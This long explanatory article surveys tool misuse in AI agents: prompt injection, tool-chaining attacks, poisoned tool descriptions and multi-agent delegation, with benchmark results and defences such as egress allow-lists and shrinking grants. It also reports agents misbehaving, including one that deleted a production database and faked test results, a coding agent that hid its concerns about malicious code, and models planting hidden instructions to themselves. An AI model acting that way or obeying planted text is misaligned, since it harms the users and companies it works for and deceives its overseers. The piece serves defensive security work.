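# Tool misuse in AI agents: egress allow-lists, tool budgets and refusing to act on ambiguity

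## What is tool misuse, and why call it an attack surface?

Tool misuse is harm that an AI agent does with a tool it has permission to use. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function that ordinary software makes available to the model, such as a database search, a payment or an outgoing email. Tool misuse can happen without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server. For example, an agent with permission to send email might send one that contains the customer list.

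### How an agent uses a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the actions. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another call or a final answer.

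Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* describes a small working example, a personal health tracker with a chat agent and twelve tools. The model chooses which tool to call and fills in the dates. One tool fetches activity records for a range of dates, and its description tells the model that the range may not exceed 365 days. The model will usually follow this instruction, but someone could trick it into asking for a century of data. The function behind the tool also checks the range and returns an error if it is too long. Most proposed controls on tool misuse are, like this check, enforced in code rather than left to the model to follow.

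An office assistant might have four tools that let it query a customer database, read web pages, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a parcel never came, and an employee asks the assistant to sort it out. The assistant looks up the order, reads the courier's tracking page, issues a refund and emails the customer. Each call is useful, but in the complaint and the tracking page the assistant read text that nobody at the company wrote.

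That text enters the same stream as the employee's request. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), traces the manipulation of agents to a lack of separation between data and instructions. In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which overrides the developer's standing instructions, from indirect injection, which arrives through outside sources. The office assistant faces both, but indirect injection is more awkward because the author of a web page needs no account at the company.

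Security engineers use "attack surface" for all the points where an outsider can get something into a system or out of it. Tools widen the surface in both directions because some bring in text and others take actions. In *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes how an adversary with access to an agent can use its tools, including some the adversary could not reach directly. For example, a stranger who can't query a customer database could get an assistant to query it by writing something the assistant will read.

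A narrower entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, is *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086). Exfiltration means getting data out to someone who shouldn't have it. The entry covers any tool that can write data. Sensitive information goes into the tool's arguments and leaves as part of an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email, creating a document or updating a customer record. A company that monitors only the assistant's outgoing email would therefore miss data leaving through other tools. A companion entry, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers tools that change or delete things, where the attacker wants to cause damage rather than steal data.

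### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard remedy for a program that can do too much is to reduce its privileges. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, wrote that every program should have "the least privilege necessary to get its job done," an idea he credited to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. If the office assistant only drafts replies, it should not have access to the refund tool.

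This advice is good, but it can't remove all the risk. If an agent's job includes refunds and email, the least privilege it needs includes both, along with much of the harm they can do. An administrator can narrow the tools further, for instance by capping refund size, but some potential for harm will remain as long as the tools are useful. Tool misuse is mostly a problem of this remaining potential for harm.

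A version of this problem existed long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One day a user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

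Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence over the system directory. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. That makes it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed the problem, because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody added a permission.

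Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

The office assistant is a deputy of the same kind. It holds the company's credentials for the database and the refund system, which customers don't have. If the wording of a complaint steers the assistant into refunding an order that the customer never placed, the assistant has used the company's authority on an outsider's behalf. OWASP uses Hardy's term for agents with higher privileges than their users, and recommends checking whether the requester has the authority to make the request.

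The origin of a string is harder to trace in an agent than it was in the compiler. At Tymshare, the user's file name was a separate argument, so a programmer could see which string had come from whom. In an agent, the employee's request, the database rows and the courier's web page all feed one model, and the address in the next email call carries no mark of its origin. Hardy's kind of repair therefore requires tracking origins outside the model. Data-flow rules, which limit what data may reach which tool based on where the data came from, are an attempt to do that.

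### OWASP's two definitions

OWASP, best known for its lists of the most serious risks in web software, has defined tool misuse twice. Its threat catalogue lists tool misuse as T2, which occurs when attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". OWASP gives the examples of a booking system that an attacker tricks into reserving 500 seats instead of one, and a customer service agent that pulls the records of valuable customers and sends them out by automated email. OWASP says T2 is hard to detect because calls that each look legitimate can form a harmful sequence.

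The later definition is ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", the second entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications of December 2025. ASI02 no longer requires an attacker. In Velida's summary, the misuse can come from prompt injection, but also from misalignment (the agent pursuing something other than what its users want), unsafe delegation to another agent, or ambiguous instructions. The entry also covers a wider range of harms. *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, maps it to T2 and to two further threats in the catalogue, resource exhaustion and abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that T2 remains in force, since OWASP updated the catalogue to match the new list.

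When OWASP (2025) announced the Top 10, it credited more than 100 researchers and practitioners and a review board that included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. A list made this way is a good guide to what practitioners worry about and gives them a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how often each kind of failure happens.

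The categories also overlap. The clearest case is an attack on Amazon's coding agent Q. An attacker got a destructive instruction into the agent's source repository, and Amazon published the altered version without noticing, although the instruction failed to run as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the incident as their example of tool misuse. OWASP's threat catalogue lists it under supply chain attacks, even in the updated version released alongside the Top 10. Both classifications are defensible, since the attacker came in through the supply chain and meant to do the damage with the agent's ordinary tools.

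### An attacker, an unclear instruction, or a mistake

The broader definition is more useful because the same harmful call can have different causes. An attacker might plant text on a web page that leads an office assistant to email customer records to a stranger. Even with no attacker, a manager might write "refund everyone affected by last week's delay" when there were two delays, and the assistant might pick one reading and issue refunds. The assistant might also mix up two customers with the same surname, even when the instruction is clear.

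The cause of a wrong refund matters more to the person choosing controls than to the customer, because a control that works against one cause may not work against another. A filter that spots planted instructions does nothing about the manager's message, which is honest but vague. A clarifying question would have settled what the manager meant, but it won't help when the assistant is confident and wrong. A ceiling on refunds limits the loss in all these cases but doesn't prevent any of them.

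Agents have misused tools through their own errors. According to OWASP, a coding agent from the software company Replit invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and unvalidated prompts. The model produced the fake database and the false results, but the systems around it allowed it to delete the real database, and the company could have fixed those systems without changing the model.

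Causes can also combine. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts plain-language commands, such as a request to clean out old items and summarize the result. "Old" has no fixed meaning, so an attacker can supply content that makes valid records count as old. The agent then deletes them and sends out the summary, along with the affected data, through channels it has permission to use. The vague word makes this attack easier, which is one reason to treat ambiguity as a security matter even though most ambiguous requests come from people who mean well.

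### Two neighbouring problems

Readers new to the field often run tool misuse together with excessive permissions and with malicious tools. The office assistant shows the difference:

| Problem | What is at fault | In the office assistant | OWASP's nearest entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | The use | It emails customer records to a stranger | T2, ASI02 |
| Excessive permissions | The grant | It can delete customer accounts, which its job never requires | T3, ASI03 |
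| Malicious tool | The tool | Its "refund" tool is an impostor that copies payment details | T17, ASI04 |

An administrator can withdraw a permission that the job doesn't need, or remove a malicious tool. But an assistant whose job is to send email needs its email tool, so neither remedy applies.

These boundaries were debated while ASI02 was being drafted. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md* (Gaurav M and Goodman), an early draft, gave as its first example an email summarizer that could also delete and send messages. A reviewer asked whether this was a classic permissions problem. The reply was that it "ABSOLUTELY" was, but that it belonged in the entry anyway because the damage depends on how the model uses the excess permission. That seems right. Excess permission is a standing condition, and the more of it an agent has, the worse an incident of misuse can be.

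The draft was stricter about malicious tools and assigned poisoned or impersonated ones to the supply chain entry. The published ASI02 nevertheless includes a control against lookalike tools. MITRE makes no such distinction in AML.T0086, where the tool that carries the data out may be legitimate or malicious. MITRE sorts techniques by what the attacker achieves, so the distinction matters less there.

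### The eight controls in ASI02

Velida quotes the entry's controls in full. In brief, they are:

1. **Least agency and least privilege:** give each tool only the rights, data, call rate and destinations that its job needs.
2. **Action-level authentication and approval:** authenticate every call, and have a person confirm the destructive or high-impact ones.
3. **Execution sandboxes and egress controls:** run code in isolation, and block all outbound destinations except those on an egress allow-list.
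4. **Policy enforcement middleware, or "intent gate":** treat the model's output as untrusted, and check the purpose and arguments of a call before running it.
5. **Adaptive tool budgeting:** set ceilings on cost, rate or tokens, and throttle or cut off an agent that exceeds them.
6. **Just-in-time and ephemeral access:** issue credentials that expire after use and work for a single session.
7. **Semantic and identity validation, or "semantic firewalls":** establish exactly which tool a name refers to, and check what a call means as well as how it is formatted.
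8. **Logging, monitoring and drift detection:** keep tamper-proof records of calls, and watch for unusual rates and sequences.

These measures are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes ask for the wrong thing, so they restrict what happens next rather than making the model immune to planted text. Several of them therefore also help against honest mistakes.

Velida counts five of the eight as fully in place in the health tracker and three as partial. The tracker lacks a central policy check, a limit on calls per session and a log of full arguments. These gaps are tolerable there because all twelve tools only read data, so a hijacked agent could not delete or alter anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to the office assistant, which moves money and sends mail.

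The seventh control includes the instruction "Fail closed on ambiguous resolution," which is easy to misread. To fail closed is to block an action when a check fails or gives no clear answer. "Resolution" here means working out which tool a name refers to. The instruction follows a requirement for full tool names and fixed versions, which is meant to stop one tool from passing for another. If two installed tools are both named "refund", the harness should run neither. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Velida's tracker because the code fixes the set of tools before the program starts.

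The phrase is much narrower than advice to refuse unclear instructions, though it can read that way out of context. The manager's message about last week's delay would easily pass the test, because there is one refund tool and its name resolves without difficulty, but the money would still go to the wrong people. The case for an agent that stops when a request has two readings comes from other sources, and this line of ASI02 doesn't support it, although the entry does list ambiguous instructions among the causes of misuse. Of the entry's eight controls, human approval, with a preview of the refunds before any money moved, is the most likely to have caught the manager's mistake.

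## How can permitted tool calls add up to harm?

A user asks an agent that manages files to compress an important document into an archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains a copy. Later the disk is nearly full, so the user asks it to delete all the archives. The agent has permission for each call and each request sounds sensible, but no copy of the document remains. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce tool-chaining attacks, where the effect depends on the whole sequence of calls.

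In their version, the user is an attacker. The same loss could happen if three colleagues made the requests over a week, each with a good reason and unaware of the other requests.

### Why checking each call fails

Suppose the harness checks every tool call before running it, considering only that call. If the agent makes the three requests in a different order, clearing the archives first, then compressing the document, then deleting the original, the document survives in its new archive. The check must return the same verdicts for both orders because the calls are the same. It therefore either blocks the order that keeps the document or allows the one that destroys it, and making the check stricter doesn't help.

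The two orders differ in the state of the disk when the clean-up runs. A harness could check that state, for instance by refusing to delete the last copy of anything. But it would then need to check more than the call itself, and someone would need to have foreseen this kind of loss.

For the office assistant, the earlier call adds information to the agent's context rather than changing what is on a disk. If the assistant reads a customer's records and then emails them to a stranger, it has leaked them using two kinds of call that it makes routinely.

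Inspecting the text of the email helps only a little, because a customer's name, home address and order number are appropriate in a message to that customer but a breach if sent to anyone else. The harness can't determine which case it is from the call alone, so it would have to track the data through the chain of calls or block the outbound step.

### How often agents finish a harmful chain

STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) automatically generates such attacks for testing. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last has to look harmless. The system runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs the ones that don't work. It then writes ordinary-sounding requests that would lead to the early calls, and has up to three conversational turns to get the agent under test to make the last call. Li and colleagues built 483 cases this way,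 in settings including banking, travel, office work and web browsing.

When the cases were run against agents based on eight models, the mean attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, was 80.0% after the first of those turns and 91.2% after the third. Seven of the agents ended between 91.3% and 95.0%. Magistral Small ended at 77.8%, but it seems to have been less able rather than more careful, since it refused only about 3% of the time. Every agent refused less than 4% of the time.

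Chaining explains only part of the 91.2%. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues compared the full method with a single message that asked for the last step alone. The full method succeeded 95.1% of the time and the single message 72.8%, so these agents often took the harmful step when simply asked. Some of the roughly 22-point difference could come from persistence, because the full method had up to three tries at the last step and the single message had one.

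The tested agents also never carried out the early steps. The system gave each agent a conversation history in which those steps had already happened, then measured whether it would finish. Li and colleagues argue that an intruder could forge such a history, so they count it as part of the attack. That's reasonable, but it means the headline figure only measures whether agents take the last step. An agent would probably have agreed to the early requests anyway, because they were so harmless.

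The results come with several other limits:

- The attacker is the user. The tests say nothing direct about a stranger who plants text on a web page.
- In the main tests the attacker knows every tool, all the data and the starting state of the environment. Few real attackers would.
- The judge that scored the attacks was GPT-4.1, the same model that planned them. The calls really ran, which guards against imaginary successes, but people did not check a sample of the scores.
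- Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.
- The models date from 2024 and 2025.

Li and colleagues ran a rough test of the effect of the attacker's knowledge. They connected GPT-4.1 to a real file system and web browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The attacking model had only the tool descriptions and had to discover everything else through tool calls. On 32 matched tasks, it succeeded 35.5% of the time with prepared chains (about 11 tasks) and 12.5% without them (4 tasks).

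They treat 95.1% and 35.5% as the ends of a realistic range. For a company worried about a stranger getting into an employee's account, the lower figure is probably the better guide, though it rests on few tasks and one model. In that setting, preparing the chain in advance nearly tripled the success rate. This is better evidence that sequences matter than the 95.1% figure.

### Telling the agent to consider the whole sequence

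Because each request looks harmless alone, Li and colleagues tried having the agent think about all of them together. They also tried some more general defences. All the defences change the agent's standing instructions or mark up its input, so none requires retraining the model. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4.1 over the 483 cases.

| Defence | What it does | First turn | Third turn |
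| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the user's text so the model can tell it from the developer's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Failure Modes | Lists ten kinds of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarization | Has the agent sum up what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | Has the agent weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
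| ToolShield | Adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The reasoning prompt cut attack success by almost 29 points on the first turn, but by less than 7 points on the third. ToolShield held up better, with third-turn attack success about 15 points below the undefended agent's. It had an advantage, though, because its guidelines came from attacks in the same environments, and a company facing its first attack of this kind wouldn't have those. Results also varied by model. On three other models, the four defences that don't learn from past attacks left third-turn success between 74.3% and 92.5%.

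In these tests, GPT-4.1 usually went ahead even though it could see the whole conversation and two of the prompts told it to consider that conversation as a whole. A checker therefore needs more than the full log to catch a harmful chain. It also has to work out the combined effect of the steps.

When Li and colleagues gave the attacking model the exact wording of the installed defence prompt, its third-turn success fell by 7 to 10 points. They had expected that this knowledge might make the defence easy to get round. Instead, the attacker's requests became more conspicuous, and the agent refused more of them or carried out a safer version. Keeping these prompts secret would apparently do little to help a defender.

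For future work, Li and colleagues recommend other defences that they did not test, namely asking the user to confirm destructive actions and comparing the state of the environment before and after. In the file example, the comparison would show that a document had disappeared, even if the requests looked innocent. They also mention MAGE, a monitor that keeps a running memory of safety-relevant events. Its developers report large reductions on replays of STAC's chains, but a replayed attack doesn't adjust when the monitor blocks it, so it is still unclear how MAGE would perform against a live attacker.

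All of these defences have drawbacks. For example, an agent that refuses more attacks may also refuse more legitimate requests to clean up a disk, and attack success rates don't measure these refusals.

### Long attacks on newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, fills two of STAC's gaps. It includes newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the agent itself produces each step of a chain instead of being given a history. AgentLAB has 644 cases in 28 environments, all of them multi-turn attacks.

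In some of these attacks, the user is the attacker and either leads the agent through a chain of harmless-looking calls or persuades it to do the whole harmful task. In the others, the attacker plants text in what the agent reads. That text may add a task to the user's own, gradually shift the agent's goal, or leave false memories for a later session. The table compares tool chaining with injecting an extra task.

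| Agent | Tool chaining | Injected task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The gap between the two columns widens in newer models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every injected task but completed nearly three quarters of the chains. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the benchmark's tasks were malicious by checking that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused to carry them out. As an agent, the same model completed 94.6% of the chaining tasks when it received them in pieces.

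(AgentLAB gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its rates for the five kinds of attack average 60.2%. The other models' overall rates match their averages, so 60.2% is the safer figure to quote.)

Spreading planted text over several turns, instead of injecting it in a single message, also made it more effective against some models. The success rate rose from about 2% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash and stayed at zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A company that tests its agent with only one planted message at a time could underestimate the risk.

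The defences in AgentLAB show the same difference between planted text and chains. On GPT-4o, a classifier that looks for instructions in the data that tools return cut the success of injected tasks from 79.9% to 12.7%. Llama Guard, which screens prompts for harmful content, cut the success of tool chaining on the same model only from 94.1% to 64.7%. A classifier can recognize a planted instruction because it is out of place in, for example, a courier's tracking page, but a chain of ordinary requests contains no such text.

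### How well current models resist planted text

Developers now publish a good deal about prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, as does Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures for 2026 models are far better than one would expect from the older rows of AgentLAB's table.

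The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. In 129 scenarios with an agent that uses a web browser, no attack succeeded. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, where the attacker had 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. Before Opus 5, Anthropic had described the Mythos 5 result as the best yet on that benchmark.

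OpenAI's figures are similar. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. The weaker result is for indirect injections, which come in text from outside sources, the kind an office assistant reads all day. The tests differ, so these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking OpenAI's model against Anthropic's. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol also predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better or worse.

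The protection offered by a low attack success rate depends on the setting and on how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat describes results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker got through within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

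If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 79% after only eight tries, since 1 − 0.822⁸ is about 0.79. Reaching that rate actually took up to 200 tries, so the chance must vary a lot between scenarios. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never succeeded in about a fifth of them. An average rate can therefore hide a few weak spots that an attacker can exploit repeatedly.

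The pseudonymous security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that 60–80% of a small sample of attacks on Opus 5 in a coding tool succeeded. A test that Anthropic commissioned had recorded a 0.00% success rate there. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a test with prepared scenarios measures only how a model handles those scenarios, while a real attacker can pick one target and keep working on it.

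For planted text, the high rates from 2024 and 2025 models are out of date, and quoting GPT-4o's 79.9% as typical would mislead readers. The newer results are much less informative about chains of requests from a user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on injected tasks but poorly on chains, so a 2.0% injection rate for Opus 5 is no reason to assume that it would stop at the last archive. Current models may well score below STAC's 91.2%, but only a new run of STAC would show by how much. The argument about the order of the calls doesn't depend on the model.

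### Testing the combination of tools

Sequences of tool calls are hard to judge as they happen, so some security advice is instead about which tools an agent has. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get it to read their text.

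To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to steer the agent, data worth taking and a way to send it out. If any of these is missing, no sequence of calls can complete the theft. A company can check for these three conditions before the agent runs, without predicting what it will do, and the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists planted text.

The office assistant fails the test because it reads the customer database, reads complaints and web pages that strangers wrote, and sends email. Reading complaints is its job, so the company can't remove that access. The company could take away the database, but then the assistant couldn't look up orders. Or it could have the assistant draft emails for an employee to send, which takes some of the employee's time but keeps most of the benefit.

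The test takes some care to apply because one tool can supply two of the ingredients. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted content, and each request it makes also sends information to whoever runs the site. The result of the test can also change when somebody adds a permission, as it did for Hardy's compiler.

The test is probably still worth applying to an agent with access to a customer database, even though injection rates are down to a few percent. An attacker can easily plant text in many places, and one success may be enough. A 2% rate might be acceptable for an agent whose only private data is the office lunch rota.

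Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, either through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta presented this as a temporary rule until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

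Meta's version differs from Willison's trifecta mainly by counting the ability to change things, so it covers damage and fraud as well as data theft. If the office assistant lost its email and web tools but kept its refund tool, it would pass Willison's test because it couldn't send data out. It would fail Meta's because a complaint could still steer it into paying refunds that nobody is owed.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. The file agent can access and delete valuable documents, but it takes instructions only from its user and reads nothing from outside. It satisfies the Rule of Two and still destroys the document. Both tests concern text from outsiders, so they give little protection when the chain of calls comes from a user's own requests, whether that user is an impostor or simply wants to free disk space.

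Meta's rule also relies on nothing carrying over between sessions. Starting a new session removes any planted text from the model's input, so an agent could read web pages in one session and handle private data in the next. This separation fails if the agent keeps notes between sessions. In AgentLAB, attacks that planted false memories succeeded 38.8% of the time even against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 67.3% against Gemini 3 Flash. An agent with a lasting memory should count as exposed to untrusted content if it has ever read any.

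An agent's own notes can be a problem even when no outsider is involved. When a long task fills the model's input, many agents replace the earlier material with a summary and continue from it. Willison (2026) highlights a report that OpenAI caught some of its models planting instructions for themselves in these summaries during training. A harness that treats everything the agent wrote as trusted would pass such an instruction straight into the next part of the task.

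## What changes when agents choose tools and delegate work at run time?

Willison's and Meta's tests depend on somebody being able to list an agent's tools before it starts. That is easy for Velida's health tracker, because its code fixes its twelve tools. Other agents look up tools while they work, or hand part of a task, along with some authority, to agents that have their own tools, which is called delegation. An office assistant without a refund tool can still cause a refund if it can ask an agent that has one.

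### Choosing a tool from its description

An agent that chooses tools at run time searches a catalogue and picks a tool whose description seems to fit. A company can therefore add a tool without changing the agent's code. Developers published 177,436 tools for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026).

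The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so anyone who can edit a description can influence the agent. Microsoft illustrates this with a finance department that approves an outside tool for checking suppliers' bank details. Later, somebody changes the tool's description to also tell the agent to send unpaid invoices. The agent uses the new description without anyone having to approve the change. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent includes the invoices in its call to the tool, and the analyst sees an ordinary answer. The tool is approved, the agent uses the analyst's own permissions, and the company allows data to be sent to that destination.

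Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's standing instructions. If the harness keeps using the approved text until someone has reviewed the new version, an unannounced edit has no effect. Every update then needs a review, and the reviewer still has to spot a description that was malicious from the start.

### How authority grows along a chain

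Surapani and colleagues trace how a request to read can end in a payment:

1. A user asks agent A to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which only requires permission to read.
2. A reads a message in which a stranger has planted a request for a payment.
3. A passes the request to a finance agent, B, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary.
4. B, which has permission to make payments, calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
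5. The payment service checks the credential and pays.

The payment service can confirm that B made the call, but it can't detect that a stranger's email led to it. Neither agent gained a new permission, but the user's read-only task could now trigger a payment because A could influence B. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a second deputy that has even less information than the first. B never received the user's request, so it couldn't check the payment against it.

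Delegation can lead to tool misuse even without an attacker. If the user writes "deal with these invoices" and agent A tells agent B to pay them, B receives a clear instruction that the user may never have meant to give.

OWASP splits these problems across three entries in its threat catalogue. Privilege compromise (T3) covers weak management of permissions, including roles that agents inherit as they work. In one scenario, an attacker uses an agent's access to move from a company's HR system into its finance system. Human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14) exploit the trust between agents. For example, a request might circulate between two agents until one grants it, assuming the other has already checked it. Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse (T16) concerns the standards that agents use to communicate. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits missing checks to approve a deletion that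 the user never agreed to.

### The ServiceNow case

The security company AppOmni found such a chain in Now Assist, the agent platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Agents on the platform can share work. By default, those that a company deploys in the same place join the same team and can find each other.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested this with an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. Costello planted text in a ticket. When an administrator asked a fairly harmless agent to process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

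The agents ran with the privileges of whoever started the task. When an administrator started it, the agents used the administrator's permissions to follow instructions from a low-level account, although nobody had stolen the administrator's password.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. This is more worrying for customers because a better model wouldn't change the defaults. AppOmni recommends that people supervise any tool that alters records or sends email, and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams. It also sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it benefits if the problem seems serious. These were a researcher's tests, and AppOmni reports no attack on a customer.

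### Experiments with several agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often this kind of attack works. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, in which some agents read files or web pages and others write or run code. The attacker controlled only a page or file that the user asked about. The planted content imitated the status messages that agents use to coordinate, so the system treated it as a report from another agent. An attack counted as a success if the system tried to run the attacker's code, which the experimenters intercepted.

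The attacks that used a malicious web page succeeded 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for one combination of model and framework. The published range may be a little low, because the rates for individual models average between about 49% and 77%. Earlier kinds of injected instruction almost never worked on the same systems.

The GPT-4o results show that a system can be unsafe even when its underlying model refuses direct requests for harm. When a user directly asked for the harmful code to be run, systems built on GPT-4o never ran it. When the request came through the planted page, they tried to run it in 58–90% of trials, depending on the framework. In several runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the coordinating agent without passing on its concern. The coordinating agent then ordered it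 to run the code.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist planted text far better, so the exact rates are out of date. The tendency to trust other agents may be harder to remove. In an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when a fellow agent made it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that current coding harnesses can present delegated text to the second agent as the user's own message. Once this had happened, attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, not counting attempts that failed earlier. Because the harness mislabels the text, training a model to obey users over outside text won't fix the problem, and could make the model more likely to comply.

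### Permissions that can only shrink

The main proposed remedy, which security engineers call attenuation, is to let an agent pass on no more authority than it has. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent at the end of a chain can use only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds. For example, B may pay invoices when it works for the finance director, but the payment fails when B works for A, whose task allows only reading.

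Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built and tested a version of this. Each grant of authority names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data that the holder may move, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. It also has a depth, which limits how many more times agents can pass it on. An agent can create a child grant from a parent grant only if:

- the child's purpose falls within the parent's;
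- data(child) ⊆ data(parent);
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent);
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent);
- depth(child) < depth(parent).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A program outside the model checks each proposed action against the grant. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant made from it, so a worker that resumes after the user has stopped the task can't continue.

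Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacked and 45 harmless tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without the monitor, data leaked in 38 of the attacked tasks (84%). With it, data leaked in 9 (20%), and the agents still completed all the harmless tasks. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job includes posting comments that outsiders can read.

They prove that no monitor of this type can close that gap. If the monitor ignores a message's content and size, it can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret when both have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination. If it allows the first, it must also allow the second. Reducing permissions can keep data from reaching forbidden destinations, but something else has to check what goes to the permitted ones.

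In a companion test with scripted agents, a fixed list of permitted destinations reduced leaks just as much, from 73% to 20%. Shrinking grants did better when a worker kept going after the user had cancelled the task, and when it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The monitor blocked all ten such attempts, while the fixed list allowed them all.

The protection depends on how narrow the first grant is. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of 45 attacks got through. At ServiceNow, if the first grant had covered everything the administrator could do, the agents could have obeyed every rule about shrinking permissions and still copied the confidential ticket. To prevent that, the first grant would have to be something like permission to categorize one ticket.

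Shrinking each grant also doesn't stop an agent from combining permitted steps badly, as the file agent did with its archives. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a check of each request against the session's earlier actions, and makes sub-agents inherit limits on spending as well as scope. Muruaga proves that prohibited combinations can't get through, but the proof requires someone to write a complete list of them.

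### Credentials for one task, and a record of who asked

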